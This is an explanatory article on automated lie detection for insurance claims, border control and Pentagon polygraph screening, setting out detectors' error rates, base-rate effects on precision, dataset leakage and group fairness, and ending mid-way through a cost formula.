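# Automated Lie Detection: False Accusations, Trust and the Human Final Decision

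## What an automated lie detector does and who acts on its result

Automated lie detection uses software to judge whether a person's statement is deceptive. The software, or detector, analyzes text, speech or video and returns a score or a verdict. Vendors sell detectors to insurers, security agencies and employers, and researchers have built thousands of experimental ones. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) counted 6,136 models in 289 research reports from the past 25 years, including only systems that analyze words.

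An automated lie detector flags statements that it classifies as deceptive. A flag becomes an accusation only when a person or an institution declares someone a liar or treats them as one, for instance by refusing to pay a claim. A wrong flag does little harm if everyone ignores it but can do a lot if it stops a payment, so it matters who acts on the result as well as how good the software is.

### Lies, deception and honest error

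Philosophers still argue about what a lie is. Under the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false to someone else, intending that person to believe it. The statement doesn't have to be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks this is false, but the comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner still lied under this definition.

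The opposite case, an honest error, matters more to anyone filing a claim. A driver who reports that the light was green because she sincerely remembers it that way has not lied, even if a traffic camera shows red.

On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a belief that one knows or thinks is false. Deception therefore requires that the person be misled, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Deception does not require a false statement, or any statement at all. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She answers truthfully that the ex has been ill for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. A claimant can do the same thing by submitting a genuine repair bill that includes work on an old dent.

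A lie differs from an error in what the speaker believed and intended, which no document records directly. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* makes this distinction for politicians, whose claims can fail a fact-check without being lies because they may believe what they say. Lie detectors try to infer the speaker's state of mind from traces that lying might leave in the body, the voice or the choice of words. A perfect lie detector would pass a driver who misremembered whether a traffic light was green, even though the driver's statement would fail a fact-check.

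### From a statement to a score

Some automated lie detectors measure physical responses during questioning and convert changes in them into a risk indicator. For example, SensAI Veritas (2026) sells software that uses an ordinary camera to measure blood flow and heart-rate variability, and looks at each person's own pattern of response. Biometric Update's *SensAI Veritas expands security screening platform with real-time risk analysis* cautions that the same responses can accompany stress or mental effort and do not by themselves establish deception.

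Detectors that use the face and voice extract features such as expressions, blinking and vocal characteristics, and a model combines them into a score. ISRAEL21c's *An AI lie detector for today's deepfake world* profiles the start-up Revealense, whose system also uses pulse and skin colour and reports levels of stress, cognition and emotion. The company claims that insurers use the results to check claimants' statements about stolen goods.

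Text-based detectors turn words into a list of numbers, and a statistical model turns the numbers into a score. In the usual procedure, as Loconte and colleagues describe it, researchers collect statements they have labelled as lies or truths, convert each statement into numbers, train a model to tell the two groups apart, and then apply the model to new statements. The conversion can be as simple as counting the words in certain categories or counting how often each word and short phrase occurs. Newer systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. An operator using a large language model can skip the training step and ask the model for a verdict.

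### One insurance claim, from statement to appeal

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used 406 written accounts of car accidents, surgery and missed deadlines, half of them truthful and half with lies embedded in them. In a hypothetical insurance claim modelled on these accounts, a driver writes that she was leaving a shopping centre, stopped at a red light and set off on green, when another car ran a red light, hit the rear of hers and sped away. Her insurer worries that she may be overstating the damage, but in this example she is telling the truth.

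The detector first converts the driver's statement into features, such as how many people and places she names and how often she mentions what she saw or heard. The model then computes a score from these features. The 2025 experiment used a fictitious classifier but a typical scale, with 50 points in each direction, from "very confident" that a statement is deceptive to "very confident" that it is truthful. In this example, the driver's score is 24 points on the deceptive side.

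The detector flags a statement if its score is above a set threshold. It would flag her statement at a threshold of 0 but not at 30. A lower threshold catches more lies but also flags more true statements. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) gives figures for this trade-off in criteria-based content analysis, a checklist that trained people use to score statements by hand. Even on a favourable estimate of the checklist's power, a threshold loose enough to catch 95% of lies also flags 75% of true statements. A threshold strict enough to flag only 1% of true statements catches fewer than 9% of lies. Someone at the vendor or the insurer has to choose a threshold based on which error they would rather make.

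With language models, the choice can be harder to see because there may be no explicit threshold to set. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) compared several models under instructions drawn from different theories of deception. The wording of the instructions partly determined how readily the models answered "lie", as a threshold would. One set of instructions made the models lean strongly towards "true" on nearly every collection of statements. Another set, when the models also had source texts to consult, moved them towards "lie" on four collections out of five.

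A case handler then sees the result. The screen might show a number, a colour or a phrase like "high risk", and it may or may not include a reason or the detector's general accuracy. According to the supplier Clearspeed (2026), customers of the insurer Ageas UK answer a short automated questionnaire with yes or no, software analyses their voices, and the results help claims handlers settle claims. Ageas introduced the system for motor claims in July 2026 and for household claims in August. Clearspeed calls its product risk assessment and refers to "indicators of potential risk" rather than lies.

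The handler then decides whether to pay the driver, ask for more evidence, pass the file to investigators or refuse the claim. This decision determines whether the flag becomes an accusation. The driver may face a delay or a second interview, lose the money, or give up the claim. Clearspeed reports that the Ageas pilot led to more fraud detection and more withdrawn claims, and presents both as success. Some of the people who withdrew were presumably lying, but others could have been honest customers who did not want the trouble, and the number of withdrawals does not show how many were honest. The announcement gives no figure for honest customers flagged.

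The last step is the appeal, if there is one. If the insurer had refused the claim because the repair invoice predates the accident, the driver could send the right invoice, but she has nothing to send that would answer a score of 24. An appeal can help her only if the person who hears it looks at evidence other than the score.

### Four outcomes and the measures that follow from them

Every verdict on a statement is one of four things: a lie flagged, a lie missed, a truth flagged or a truth passed. The same scheme works for human judges, and human figures make a convenient example. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying, with no training or equipment. On their averages, 100 lies and 100 truths come out like this:

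| | Judged a lie | Judged true |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lies | 47 (lie flagged) | 53 (lie missed) |
| 100 truths | 39 (truth flagged) | 61 (truth passed) |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, here 108 out of 200, or 54%.

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. In the table, 47 of the 86 "lie" verdicts are right, so precision is about 55%. Bond and DePaulo got an average of 55.84% across the samples that judged equal numbers of lies and truths. Nearly half of the people judged to be lying were telling the truth. One can also calculate precision for accusations by counting only the cases in which somebody acted.

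The false accusation rate is the share of honest statements whose authors get accused. It would be 39% if every "lie" verdict in the table led to an accusation. In practice, a handler may decide not to act on some flags, which lowers the rate, or may accuse honest people whom the detector passed, which raises it. The rate therefore depends on both the detector and the people who act on its results, and testing the software alone measures only the share of honest statements it flags.

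The false accusation rate is the share of honest people who are accused of lying, while precision is the share of flagged people who were lying. They are easy to confuse because both depend on how many honest people are flagged. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of statements in the group that are lies. In most experiments the base rate is one half, as it was for 343 of the 384 groups of judges that Bond and DePaulo analysed. Where lies are rarer, a larger share of the flagged statements are honest, so precision drops even if the detector works exactly as before.

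An institution may be able to fill in only a little of this table. Veritas, a South African platform, scores insurance claims for fraud from records and documents, so it is not a lie detector, but it has the same four outcomes. ITWeb's *Veritas thwarts R100m in fraudulent insurance claims* reports its owner's statement that in 2026 the platform assessed more than 150,000 claims and flagged over 10,000, and that investigators found more than 2,100 frauds. By the company's own count, precision was roughly one in five. Investigators do not check every claim, so the number of frauds among the roughly 140,000 that passed is unknown, and so is the base rate.

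AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the scores separate lies from truths over all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a more deceptive score than a randomly chosen truth, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If the scores of lies and of truths each follow a bell curve of the same width, the two settings that Brennen and Magnussen describe correspond to an AUC of about 0.75. The same method flags three quarters of true statements at one setting and misses nine lies in ten at the other. AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but a claimant cannot tell from it how likely she is to be flagged.

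### How well people do without a detector

People distinguish lies from truths with an average accuracy of 54%, only slightly better than a coin toss. Automated systems that work on text average about 74% in published tests with equal numbers of lies and truths. Human accuracy varies little between samples. In half of the samples that Bond and DePaulo collected, the average score was between 50% and 58%, and the best sample reached 73%. Experience does not seem to help much. In 19 studies, police officers, judges, auditors and other presumed experts judged the same statements as laypeople and did no better.

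One reason is that people look for the wrong things. Many believe that liars avoid eye contact and fidget, but *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* cites an earlier meta-analysis in which nearly 75% of 158 possible cues had no relation to deception. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people who could only watch a silent video were right 50.5% of the time, about the same as chance. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest on video whether or not they were lying, so an honest claimant with a lot of money at stake may look less honest too.

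I would not, however, read 54% as the accuracy of a claims department.

The judges in these experiments had to decide on the spot, from words and demeanour alone. Outside the laboratory, as Bond and DePaulo note, people mostly discover lies days or weeks later, through physical evidence or third parties. A handler has invoices and photographs, and time to check them. Brennen and Magnussen recommend that interviewers in general look for statements that contradict established facts or the person's own earlier account.

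The table also shows that people judged about 56% of statements to be true although only half were, so they recognised truths more often than lies. This tendency to believe, called truth bias, protects honest speakers but lets more liars through.

According to the communication researcher Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, and ordinarily do not even consider that they might be hearing a lie. Levine regards this as sensible because most people are honest most of the time and communication would break down without it. The drawback, Levine (2021) writes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, is that people in this state believe lies as well as honest messages.

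Bond and DePaulo offer a more social explanation, that people are reluctant to call a statement a lie because doing so implies that the speaker is a liar, which is a serious charge. This is compatible with Levine's account, but the two suggest different effects for a detector. On Levine's account, a flag could prompt suspicion, because warnings from third parties are among the things that lead people to stop assuming honesty. A flag might also make the charge easier to bring, as Bond and DePaulo's explanation suggests, since the handler can point to the software. Either effect may be only partial, because in Levine's first experiment on the subject, even participants whom the researchers had made highly suspicious still leaned towards belief.

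### Three ways of using the result

An institution can let the handler who reads the driver's statement choose whether to see the detector's score, or it can show the score on every file. A 2024 experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, which Loconte and colleagues summarise, compared these two arrangements with having no detector. When the detector predicted that a statement was a lie, participants who had asked for the prediction were more likely to follow it than those who saw it automatically. The same software can therefore lead to different numbers of accusations, depending on how the institution makes it available.

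Finally, a lie detector's result can trigger a consequence automatically. The software company SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* (2026) describes a system for screening images in insurance claims in which a risk score can support automatic approval, referral to a human reviewer or rejection. That system screens images rather than statements, but the same kind of rule could be applied to a lie detector's results. If every flag leads to a rejection without human intervention, the false accusation rate is the share of true statements that are flagged.

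Real systems can combine these uses. SensAI Veritas markets its checkpoint product as "Autonomous Triage. Human Decision." The system uses rules set by the customer to send each traveller or employee to either routine clearance or further assessment. Officers can override it and keep the final authority. The company states that its indicators are "not proof of deception or wrongdoing". But the system makes the referral before an officer decides anything, and an hour of further questioning is already a consequence for an honest person with a flight to catch.

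## Checking whether a detector works on the people it will judge

An accuracy figure describes how a detector did on one set of statements from one set of people. An insurer or a border agency wants to know how it will do on its own customers or travellers, who lie about other things, for other reasons and with more to lose. Five questions to the supplier help to show how far the figure is likely to carry over:

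- Does anyone know for certain which of the test statements were lies?
- Did people in the test lie because a researcher told them to, or because they chose to?
- Did the developers keep the test's speakers and topics out of the training data?
- Does the detector still work on a new topic and a new population?
- Does it flag honest people from some groups more often than honest people from others?

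### No behaviour occurs only in lying

A breath test for alcohol works because little else puts that much alcohol on a person's breath. AI lie detection similarly depends on some cue, or combination of cues, being unique to deception. In a 2024 article summarised in the University of Würzburg's *Warning from the Scientific Community* (2024), the psychologists Kristina Suchotzki and Matthias Gamer argue that decades of research have not found one and that no theory gives a convincing reason to expect one.

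Stress is the best-known substitute. A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance. These can change when someone lies, but they can also change for other reasons, as Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector* notes, citing a 2003 report from the US National Academies. A liar's heart may beat faster because he fears getting caught. The driver who stopped at the red light may react the same way because she fears that nobody will believe her, or because she is reliving the crash. A more precise sensor would still not show which of them was lying.

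Words look somewhat more promising. Brennen and Magnussen point out that liars and honest people both try to appear calm, but have different reasons for saying more or less. An honest person can report whatever she remembers, while a liar has to invent details, keep track of them and worry that someone will check. But an honest person with a poor memory also gives few details. They also describe a simulation study of verbal and nonverbal cues by the psychologist Timothy Luke. It found that even a slight preference among journals for positive findings would be enough to produce the current published evidence if none of these cues helped people spot a lie.

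Developers can reply that software does not need one strong cue. Wasiq Khan, who helped build a machine-learning detector in an EU project, argues in *Detecting Deception* (Communications of the ACM) that lying shows in complex clues in speech, face and gesture that people cannot easily observe. Suchotzki and Gamer treat it as an empirical question whether such systems can become accurate enough.

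Because no cue is unique to lying, a detector's results depend on what else differed between the liars and the honest people in the test. In a well-run experiment, everyone sits in the same room and answers the same questions, so a faster pulse among the liars probably has something to do with lying. At an airport, a faster pulse may come from running to the gate. Suchotzki and Gamer would therefore confine AI lie detection to highly structured situations with few alternative explanations for such cues, and Gamer warns that loosely controlled mass screening drastically increases the number of honest people flagged.

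### Does anyone know which test statements were lies?

In a laboratory, researchers usually know what happened. Outside it, they often have to use a substitute for the truth, and the detector learns to predict the substitute.

In one widely used collection of courtroom videos, a guilty verdict makes a clip deceptive, and an acquittal or exoneration makes it truthful. An innocent defendant who denied the crime but was convicted and never exonerated would therefore be labelled deceptive. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested a range of models on the collection's 121 clips, 61 labelled deceptive and 60 truthful. One neural network that used words, sound and picture matched the labels 83% of the time, but that figure measures agreement with the courts. If jurors distrusted defendants who seemed nervous, a model could score well by labelling those defendants deceptive.

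Fact-checks are another substitute. Brennen and Magnussen mention an analysis that distinguished Donald Trump's factually correct tweets from his incorrect ones with a hit rate of 74%. Some of the incorrect tweets may have been honest errors, so the figure does not measure how well the method finds lies.

An insurer's files on past claims record which ones the handlers refused, and some of those claimants were honest. A detector trained on these files would learn to imitate the handlers, including their mistakes, and the insurer's own test would count each repeated mistake as a success.

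### Did people lie on instruction or by choice?

The simplest way to know which statements are lies is to tell people when to lie, as in the Miami University Deception Detection Database (MU3D). Its eighty volunteers each described someone they liked and someone they disliked, once truthfully and once falsely, which produced 320 videos, half of them lies.

Volunteers who lie on instruction have done nothing wrong and lose nothing if nobody believes them. A fraudster has chosen to lie, has probably prepared, and may be good at it. A detector can do well on volunteers by picking up signs of improvisation and then miss a rehearsed story. Honest volunteers also differ from honest claimants because they have no reason to fear disbelief, so testing on them can't establish how often the detector would flag a frightened claimant who is telling the truth. That rate is the figure that matters most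 for false accusations.

In some datasets, only the liars were writing to instructions. Miah and colleagues also used a set of 1,600 hotel reviews, half of them real reviews from sites such as TripAdvisor and half made up by people whom researchers had paid. Several models trained on these reviews classified between 86% and 90% of them correctly. But the fake reviews differ from the real ones in more than honesty, because their writers were completing an assignment rather than describing a stay. A model that recognises paid writing would score highly on this set but be of little use for detecting when a real guest exaggerates a complaint.

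Researchers can instead give people a chance to misbehave and then question them. In one design, participants play a trivia game in which they can cheat, and an interviewer afterwards asks whether they did. The cheats lie by choice, which makes this closer to fraud. But people who choose to cheat may differ in temperament from those who don't, and a detector might pick up that difference rather than the lying.

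*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, judged recordings of people, including interviews about cheating. The studies differed in what the speakers talked about and for how long, whether the model received video or only sound, what share of the speakers were lying, and which persona the model adopted. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025) puts the number of simulated judges at more than 19,000, but they were all the same model playing different roles, so they could all share a mistake built into it.

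The model judged more than three quarters of the people in the cheating interviews to be liars. In one of the studies it caught 85.8% of the lies but recognised only 19.5% of the truths. With 100 liars and 100 honest people, it would flag about 86 of the liars and about 80 of the honest people, for an accuracy of 53%, even though a supplier could truthfully advertise that it catches 86% of lies.

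### Did the developers keep test speakers and topics out of training?

A model tested on speakers who were also in its training data may label their statements by recognising the person instead of detecting lies. Suppose a convicted defendant appears in five courtroom clips, with the same face, shirt and background in each. A model trained on four of the clips can label the fifth correctly without having learned anything about lying. To prevent this problem, called leakage, developers have to put all of a person's statements in either the training set or the test set.

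Miah and colleagues divided each collection into four parts, trained on three and tested on the fourth, repeating this so that each part was tested once. They stratified the parts, which normally means keeping the same balance of lies and truths in each. Stratifying alone does not keep all of a speaker's clips in the same part, and some people appear more than once in the courtroom collection.

Their results give some reason to suspect that a neural network learned to recognise defendants and courtrooms rather than signs of lying. It scored 82% on the courtroom clips from the pictures alone. Two general-purpose video models that had no training examples from the collection scored 51% and 52% from the pictures, which is about chance. The same kind of picture-only network scored only 54% on MU3D, where every speaker tells two lies and two truths, so recognising a face does not help. The courtroom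 network may instead have found real signs of lying that the volunteers in MU3D did not show. A test that keeps all of a defendant's clips in either the training set or the test set would help to settle the question.

A model can also use the topic of a statement to guess whether it is false. If most of the false statements in the training data are about stolen phones and most of the true ones are about car accidents, a model can get good results by flagging every statement about a stolen phone. The test has to include topics that have both true and false statements in the training data, as well as topics that don't appear there.

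Accuracy also looks too high when researchers report the best result they could have obtained with hindsight. Brennen and Magnussen cite a reanalysis of criteria-based content analysis, the hand-scored checklist. Researchers had reported the best separation that statistics could achieve as if it were the performance of people using the checklist. The reanalysis estimated that this added about 12 percentage points, so an apparent accuracy of 70% would fall to 58%. A buyer should therefore ask whether the supplier fixed the threshold before seeing the test results.

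### Does it work on a new topic and a new population?

In Markowitz and Levine's studies, the model's results varied widely with the topic. It was most accurate, at 57.7%, when people talked about their feelings towards friends, and it classified 71.7% of those statements as true. If lies and truths were equally common, these figures imply that it flagged about 36% of the lies and 21% of the truths. In the study with the 19.5% figure, it flagged about 80% of the truths. The same software could therefore be nearly four times as likely to flag an honest speaker in one setting as in another.

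The model's worst result came from interviews that human judges classify with more than 70% accuracy. Its accuracy on them fell to 15.9% when Markowitz and Levine changed the share of liars from half to what they considered realistic.

A different model may err in a different direction. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) reports that several models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek's R1, did well on truths and poorly on lies. A supplier that replaces the language model in its product may therefore change who gets flagged, and should repeat the tests.

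*Lie detection and language models* (Philosophy bear, 2026), an August 2026 blog post that has not been peer reviewed, reported a more impressive result. It analysed the MU3D transcripts with Ministral-3-8B, a small language model that predicts the next word of a text. The method used logistic regression, a simple statistical technique, to find a weighted combination of the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) that separated lies from truths, rather than asking the model whether a statement was true. Statements of liking and disliking had separate regressions. Each was trained on seven eighths of the data and used to make predictions for the remaining eighth, in rotation.

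This method classified 238 of 318 statements correctly, or 74.8%. People who watched the videos got 51.8% right, and a baseline text model that Miah and colleagues trained on the same collection got 68%. The method's accuracy rose to 87.4% when it had to pick the lie from a pair of statements by the same person, one true and one false. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, a far larger model, got 69.2% on these pairs when the blogger asked it directly. In a third version, the method also used the speaker's other two statements, labelled as true or false, and reached 94.3%. The blogger warns of possible leakage in this version and calls the result provisional.

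The two higher figures depend on information that insurers don't have when they handle ordinary claims. The blogger argues that investigators in serious cases can often collect earlier statements whose truth they know. An insurer with a new customer has one statement and nothing to compare it with, so 74.8% is the relevant figure.

Even that figure seems to come from something other than lying. In MU3D, anyone who falsely claims to like a person actually dislikes them, so a model can correctly label the statement a lie by detecting dislike beneath the praise. When someone falsely claims to dislike a person, the sign of the lie is warmth beneath the criticism. The blogger found this pattern. The combination of activations that separated true from false praise was unrelated, or even slightly opposed, to the one that separated true from false criticism. The method therefore appears to detect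 how the speaker feels about someone. A driver who says the light was green isn't hiding such a feeling, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the method would work on that statement.

A detector can also perform worse on a new population, and developers are not the best people to test for this. EyeDetect, a commercial product from Converus, tries to detect deception from the eyes. In 2020, a member of the company's own advisory board said he did not use it (quoted in The Intercept, 2023). He explained that the database was still relatively small and came mostly from one laboratory, and that he would be reluctant to use the system in the field until other people had replicated the results. Suchotzki and Gamer likewise want developers to validate an algorithm on a large, independent set of data before anyone considers using it.

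An insurer could come closest to a proper test by running the detector on its own recent claims, having investigators check a random sample of claims, whether or not the detector flagged them, and hiding the scores from claims handlers.

### Are the errors the same for different groups?

A detector can be accurate on average and still flag honest people far more often in one group than in another. People's physical responses differ for reasons unrelated to honesty. The psychologist David Lykken, quoted in a Federation of American Scientists piece about him, reported that Bedouin examinees in the Negev desert reacted much less to the polygraph than Israeli Jews did. A threshold set for one of these groups would produce a different error rate in the other.

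Illness and disability may have similar effects. The US Justice Department has warned that emotion-recognition software used to judge workers' competence can discriminate against capable people with intellectual or developmental disabilities, according to Military Times' *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (2026). Participants in focus groups for *Ethics and Fairness Considerations in AI-Based Deception Detection Technologies* worried that software would mistake symptoms of psychological disorders, or discomfort in therapy, for deception. Thirteen of the 18 participants also raised cultural bias. These concerns suggest which groups a test should include, though they are not measured errors.

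The test compares the share of honest statements that the detector flags in each group. It is hard to find enough people for this. MU3D is unusually careful for this field, with 20 Black men, 20 Black women, 20 white men and 20 white women, but it has only about 40 honest statements per group. If a detector flagged 10 of the 40, the true rate for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 40%. Honest members of one group could therefore face twice the risk of another's without the test showing it clearly. A supplier that reports finding no difference between groups should also say how many honest people from each group it tested.

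Even a detector that passes all these tests may become less accurate once people learn what it measures and adapt to it.

### iBorderCtrl at the European border

iBorderCtrl was an EU-funded research project that developed a lie detector for border control, with Hungary, Greece and Latvia as the places for its trials. Travellers would answer questions from an animated border guard through a webcam before their trip. The project built in Silent Talker, an earlier system that computed a deception score from video. Both have since disappeared, according to Clubic's *Le Pentagone veut moderniser son polygraphe avec l’IA*.

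In the developers' published test of the deception detector, about 30 volunteers acted out a scenario about packing a suitcase and either lied or told the truth to an animated guard. The reported accuracy was about 75%. The researchers knew who was lying, so they could check the detector's judgments against the truth. But the test is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on real travellers, because the liars were playing a part and no honest volunteer risked missing a holiday.

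With so few people, the measured accuracy is uncertain. A detector that gets three quarters of 30 people right could have a true accuracy of less than 60% or more than 85%. Dividing 30 people by sex, ethnicity or age would leave groups too small to compare error rates reliably. Testing volunteers who discuss a suitcase also doesn't show how the system would treat a tired traveller answering questions in a foreign language about a trip that matters to her.

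The German politician Patrick Breyer sued the EU agency that managed the grant, seeking documents about the project, including its ethical and legal assessments. In December 2021 the EU's General Court annulled part of the agency's refusal but allowed it to withhold other material to protect the commercial interests of the companies and institutes involved. The Court of Justice dismissed his appeal in September 2023. A public body that wants outsiders to be able to check a detector would do better to require in the contract that the test results be published, before anyone can object on grounds of commercial secrecy.

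### The Pentagon's polygraph modernisation

The US Defense Department is trying to modernise the polygraph, which it uses to vet staff and look for insider threats. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency runs the project. Budget documents call it Polygraph+ or Polygraph Next and plan about $30 million through 2031 for AI scoring algorithms and sensors that measure the body without touching it. Congress had not approved the request as of late September 2026, according to Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026).

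In July 2026 a Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, said that the AI models had trained mainly on data from laboratory studies with volunteers. Slides that journalists obtained through a records request show work since 2019 on models to detect "deceptive speech". An early Air Force model trained on text from Twitter and Reddit, among other sources. An Air Force research official explained that this was to teach the software everyday language, and acknowledged that any prototype would need further rigorous testing before use. Another slide lists a goal of 75% accuracy, but for interpreting an interviewee's feelings. A system that met this goal could correctly report that an applicant is afraid without indicating whether she is lying.

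In a later statement, on 30 September, DCSA described a narrower project. It said that active research and development for what it now called "Modernizing Polygraph" does not include generative AI, large language models, or analysis of facial expressions or the voice. It said it would keep monitoring these technologies for possible later use. Military Times notes that the agency did not address the other kinds of AI model that the slides present as tools for finding deceptive speech, and that it declined to explain the project's scope.

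If the statement is complete, some of the parts with the weakest support are gone. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, harshly criticized voice stress analysis, for example. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) quotes their remark that a cardboard box covered in foil would be far cheaper and could still convince people that a lie detector was at work. But the current budget includes thermal imaging, which JASON found unproven for detecting deception, like most of the contact-free sensors it reviewed. Even with the exclusions, software that scores pulse and breathing still has to distinguish a liar's fear from an honest person's.

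The models are trained on laboratory volunteers, whose situation is very different from that of the people under examination. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon issues polygraph tests in hunt for leakers of munition shortages* describes how investigators questioned senior officers and civilian staff about leaks to the press. Unlike study volunteers, people questioned in this way may lose their careers over the result, so they have much more reason to be nervous, whether or not they leaked anything.

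An earlier Pentagon project tested a detector based on eye movements on the department's own people. The system had reached live testing at the Defense Intelligence Agency by 2022, and budget documents described the results for personnel in specialised training as mixed. Biometric Update reports that development continued, with the department's credibility-assessment centre commissioning a national laboratory to write a new decision algorithm and Congress adding $3 million. Digital Trends says that DCSA, which runs the new programme, has published no evidence that machine learning overcomes the known limits of the polygraph. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the developers separated training from test data, or how often the software flags honest people in different groups.

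Training a detector on real examinations instead of laboratory studies would make its data more representative of the people it will judge. DCSA plans to store examination data centrally and use it to refine the software. But the legal scholar Marion Oswald, whom Qubit cites, objects that nobody knows whether the results of past examinations were correct, so they offer no reliable baseline. An old file records how an employee's body reacted and what the examiner concluded, but not whether the employee lied, unless they confessed or other evidence turned up. A model trained on such files would mostly learn to reproduce past examiners' conclusions.

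## Estimating how many honest people will be accused

A proper test of a detector measures both the share of lies it catches and the share of true statements it flags. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* recommends that researchers report accuracy on lies and on truths separately, because a method that often flags honest speakers produces many false accusations where lies are rare. With these two figures and the base rate of lying, an institution can estimate how many honest people a detector will flag and how many of its flags will be wrong.

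### Counting flags in 10,000 statements

von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) trained a text detector on descriptions of weekend plans for *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*. It catches 80.78% of lies and passes 52.94% of true statements, so it flags the other 47.06%. Suppose an insurer runs it on 10,000 statements and it performs just as well there. The results depend on how many of the statements are lies:

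| | Half are lies | 5% are lies |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged | 4,039 | 404 |
| Lies missed | 961 | 96 |
| Truths flagged | 2,353 | 4,471 |
| Truths passed | 2,647 | 5,029 |
| Precision | 63% | 8% |

Both columns use the same detector, but 4,471 of its 4,875 flags in the second are wrong. If the honest driver from the insurance example is in this group and the detector flags her, a handler who knows nothing else about her should raise the estimated chance that she is lying from 5% to 8%.

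The handlers will accuse 4,471 honest people if they act on every flag from the detector, and 447 if they act on one in ten of the mistaken flags.

### Bayes' rule

The same calculation works for any detector and any group. Let b be the base rate, s the share of lies that the detector catches and f the share of truths that it flags. Correct flags make up b × s of all statements, and mistaken flags make up (1 − b) × f. Precision is therefore:

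precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence. The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of lying after a flag are the odds before it multiplied by s/f, which is how many times as likely the detector is to flag a lie as a truth. For the example detector, s/f is 0.8078/0.4706, or about 1.72. At a base rate of 5%, the odds of lying are 1 to 19 before a flag and 1.72 to 19, or roughly 1 to 11, after it.

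### A detector that is right 90% of the time

A better detector helps, but less than its accuracy figure suggests. Suppose that one catches 90% of lies and passes 90% of truths. When 5% of 10,000 statements are lies, it flags 450 liars and 950 honest people, so about a third of its flags are correct. Precision falls quickly for both detectors as lies become rarer:

| Base rate | Example detector | 90% detector |
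|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63% | 90% |
| 20% | 30% | 69% |
| 10% | 16% | 50% |
| 5% | 8% | 32% |
| 1% | 2% | 8% |

An insurer might want nine out of ten flags to be correct. If 5% of 10,000 statements are lies and the detector catches 80% of them, it makes 400 correct flags. It can then wrongly flag only 44 of the 9,500 honest statements, so it would have to clear about 99.5% of them.

No foreseeable detector of verbal deception is that accurate, and even the 90% detector is hypothetical. Loconte and colleagues found a pooled average accuracy of about 74% and think the evidence is converging on a ceiling of 70% to 75%.

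Another reason overall accuracy is a poor guide here is that it can be high even when no lies are caught. If 5% of customers lie, an insurer that believes every customer will be right 95% of the time, more often than the 90% detector.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied this arithmetic to US national security staff. Its committee of scientists assumed 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an AUC of 0.90, which is better than they expected of any polygraph in practice. They worked out the results at a loose threshold, which catches most spies, and at a strict one, which spares most loyal employees:

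| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |

At the loose threshold, one in 200 people who fail is a spy, compared with about one in 20 at the strict threshold. The strict test classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, but eight of the ten spies pass it and keep their access. Passing it only slightly lowers the chance that an employee is a spy, from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,245.

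The National Research Council also calculated the test's results for a hypothetical group of 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty. In this group, 83% of those who fail at the loose threshold are guilty, as are 98% of those who fail at the strict one. A police force could therefore be satisfied with a test that would be useless for finding spies.

The base rate matters far more than the quality of the test. At the loose threshold, with one spy per 1,000 employees, the council's figures show about 200 loyal employees failing for every spy caught if the AUC is 0.90, and about 740 if the AUC is 0.60, which is little better than chance. The weaker test raises the ratio less than fourfold. Moving from one spy per 1,000 to a group in which half are guilty lowers it about a thousandfold.

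Several agencies seem to have preferred a strict threshold. The Defense Department reported that 290 of 8,784 people, or 3%, showed significant responses or gave substantive information in one set of examinations. The National Research Council inferred from this share that most serious security threats who took the test would pass. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2007) records that in October 2006 the department stopped screening applicants and employees unless there was a specific cause. A later update by the Congressional Research Service describes a reduction in the number of employees covered, from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

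### How sure to be before accusing someone

Whether a given precision is high enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the probability that a person is lying, given everything the handler knows. Let F be the cost of accusing an honest person and M the cost of letting a lie pass. Accusing the person has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if they are honest. Believing them has an expected cost of p × M. Accusing is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

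p > F / (F + M)

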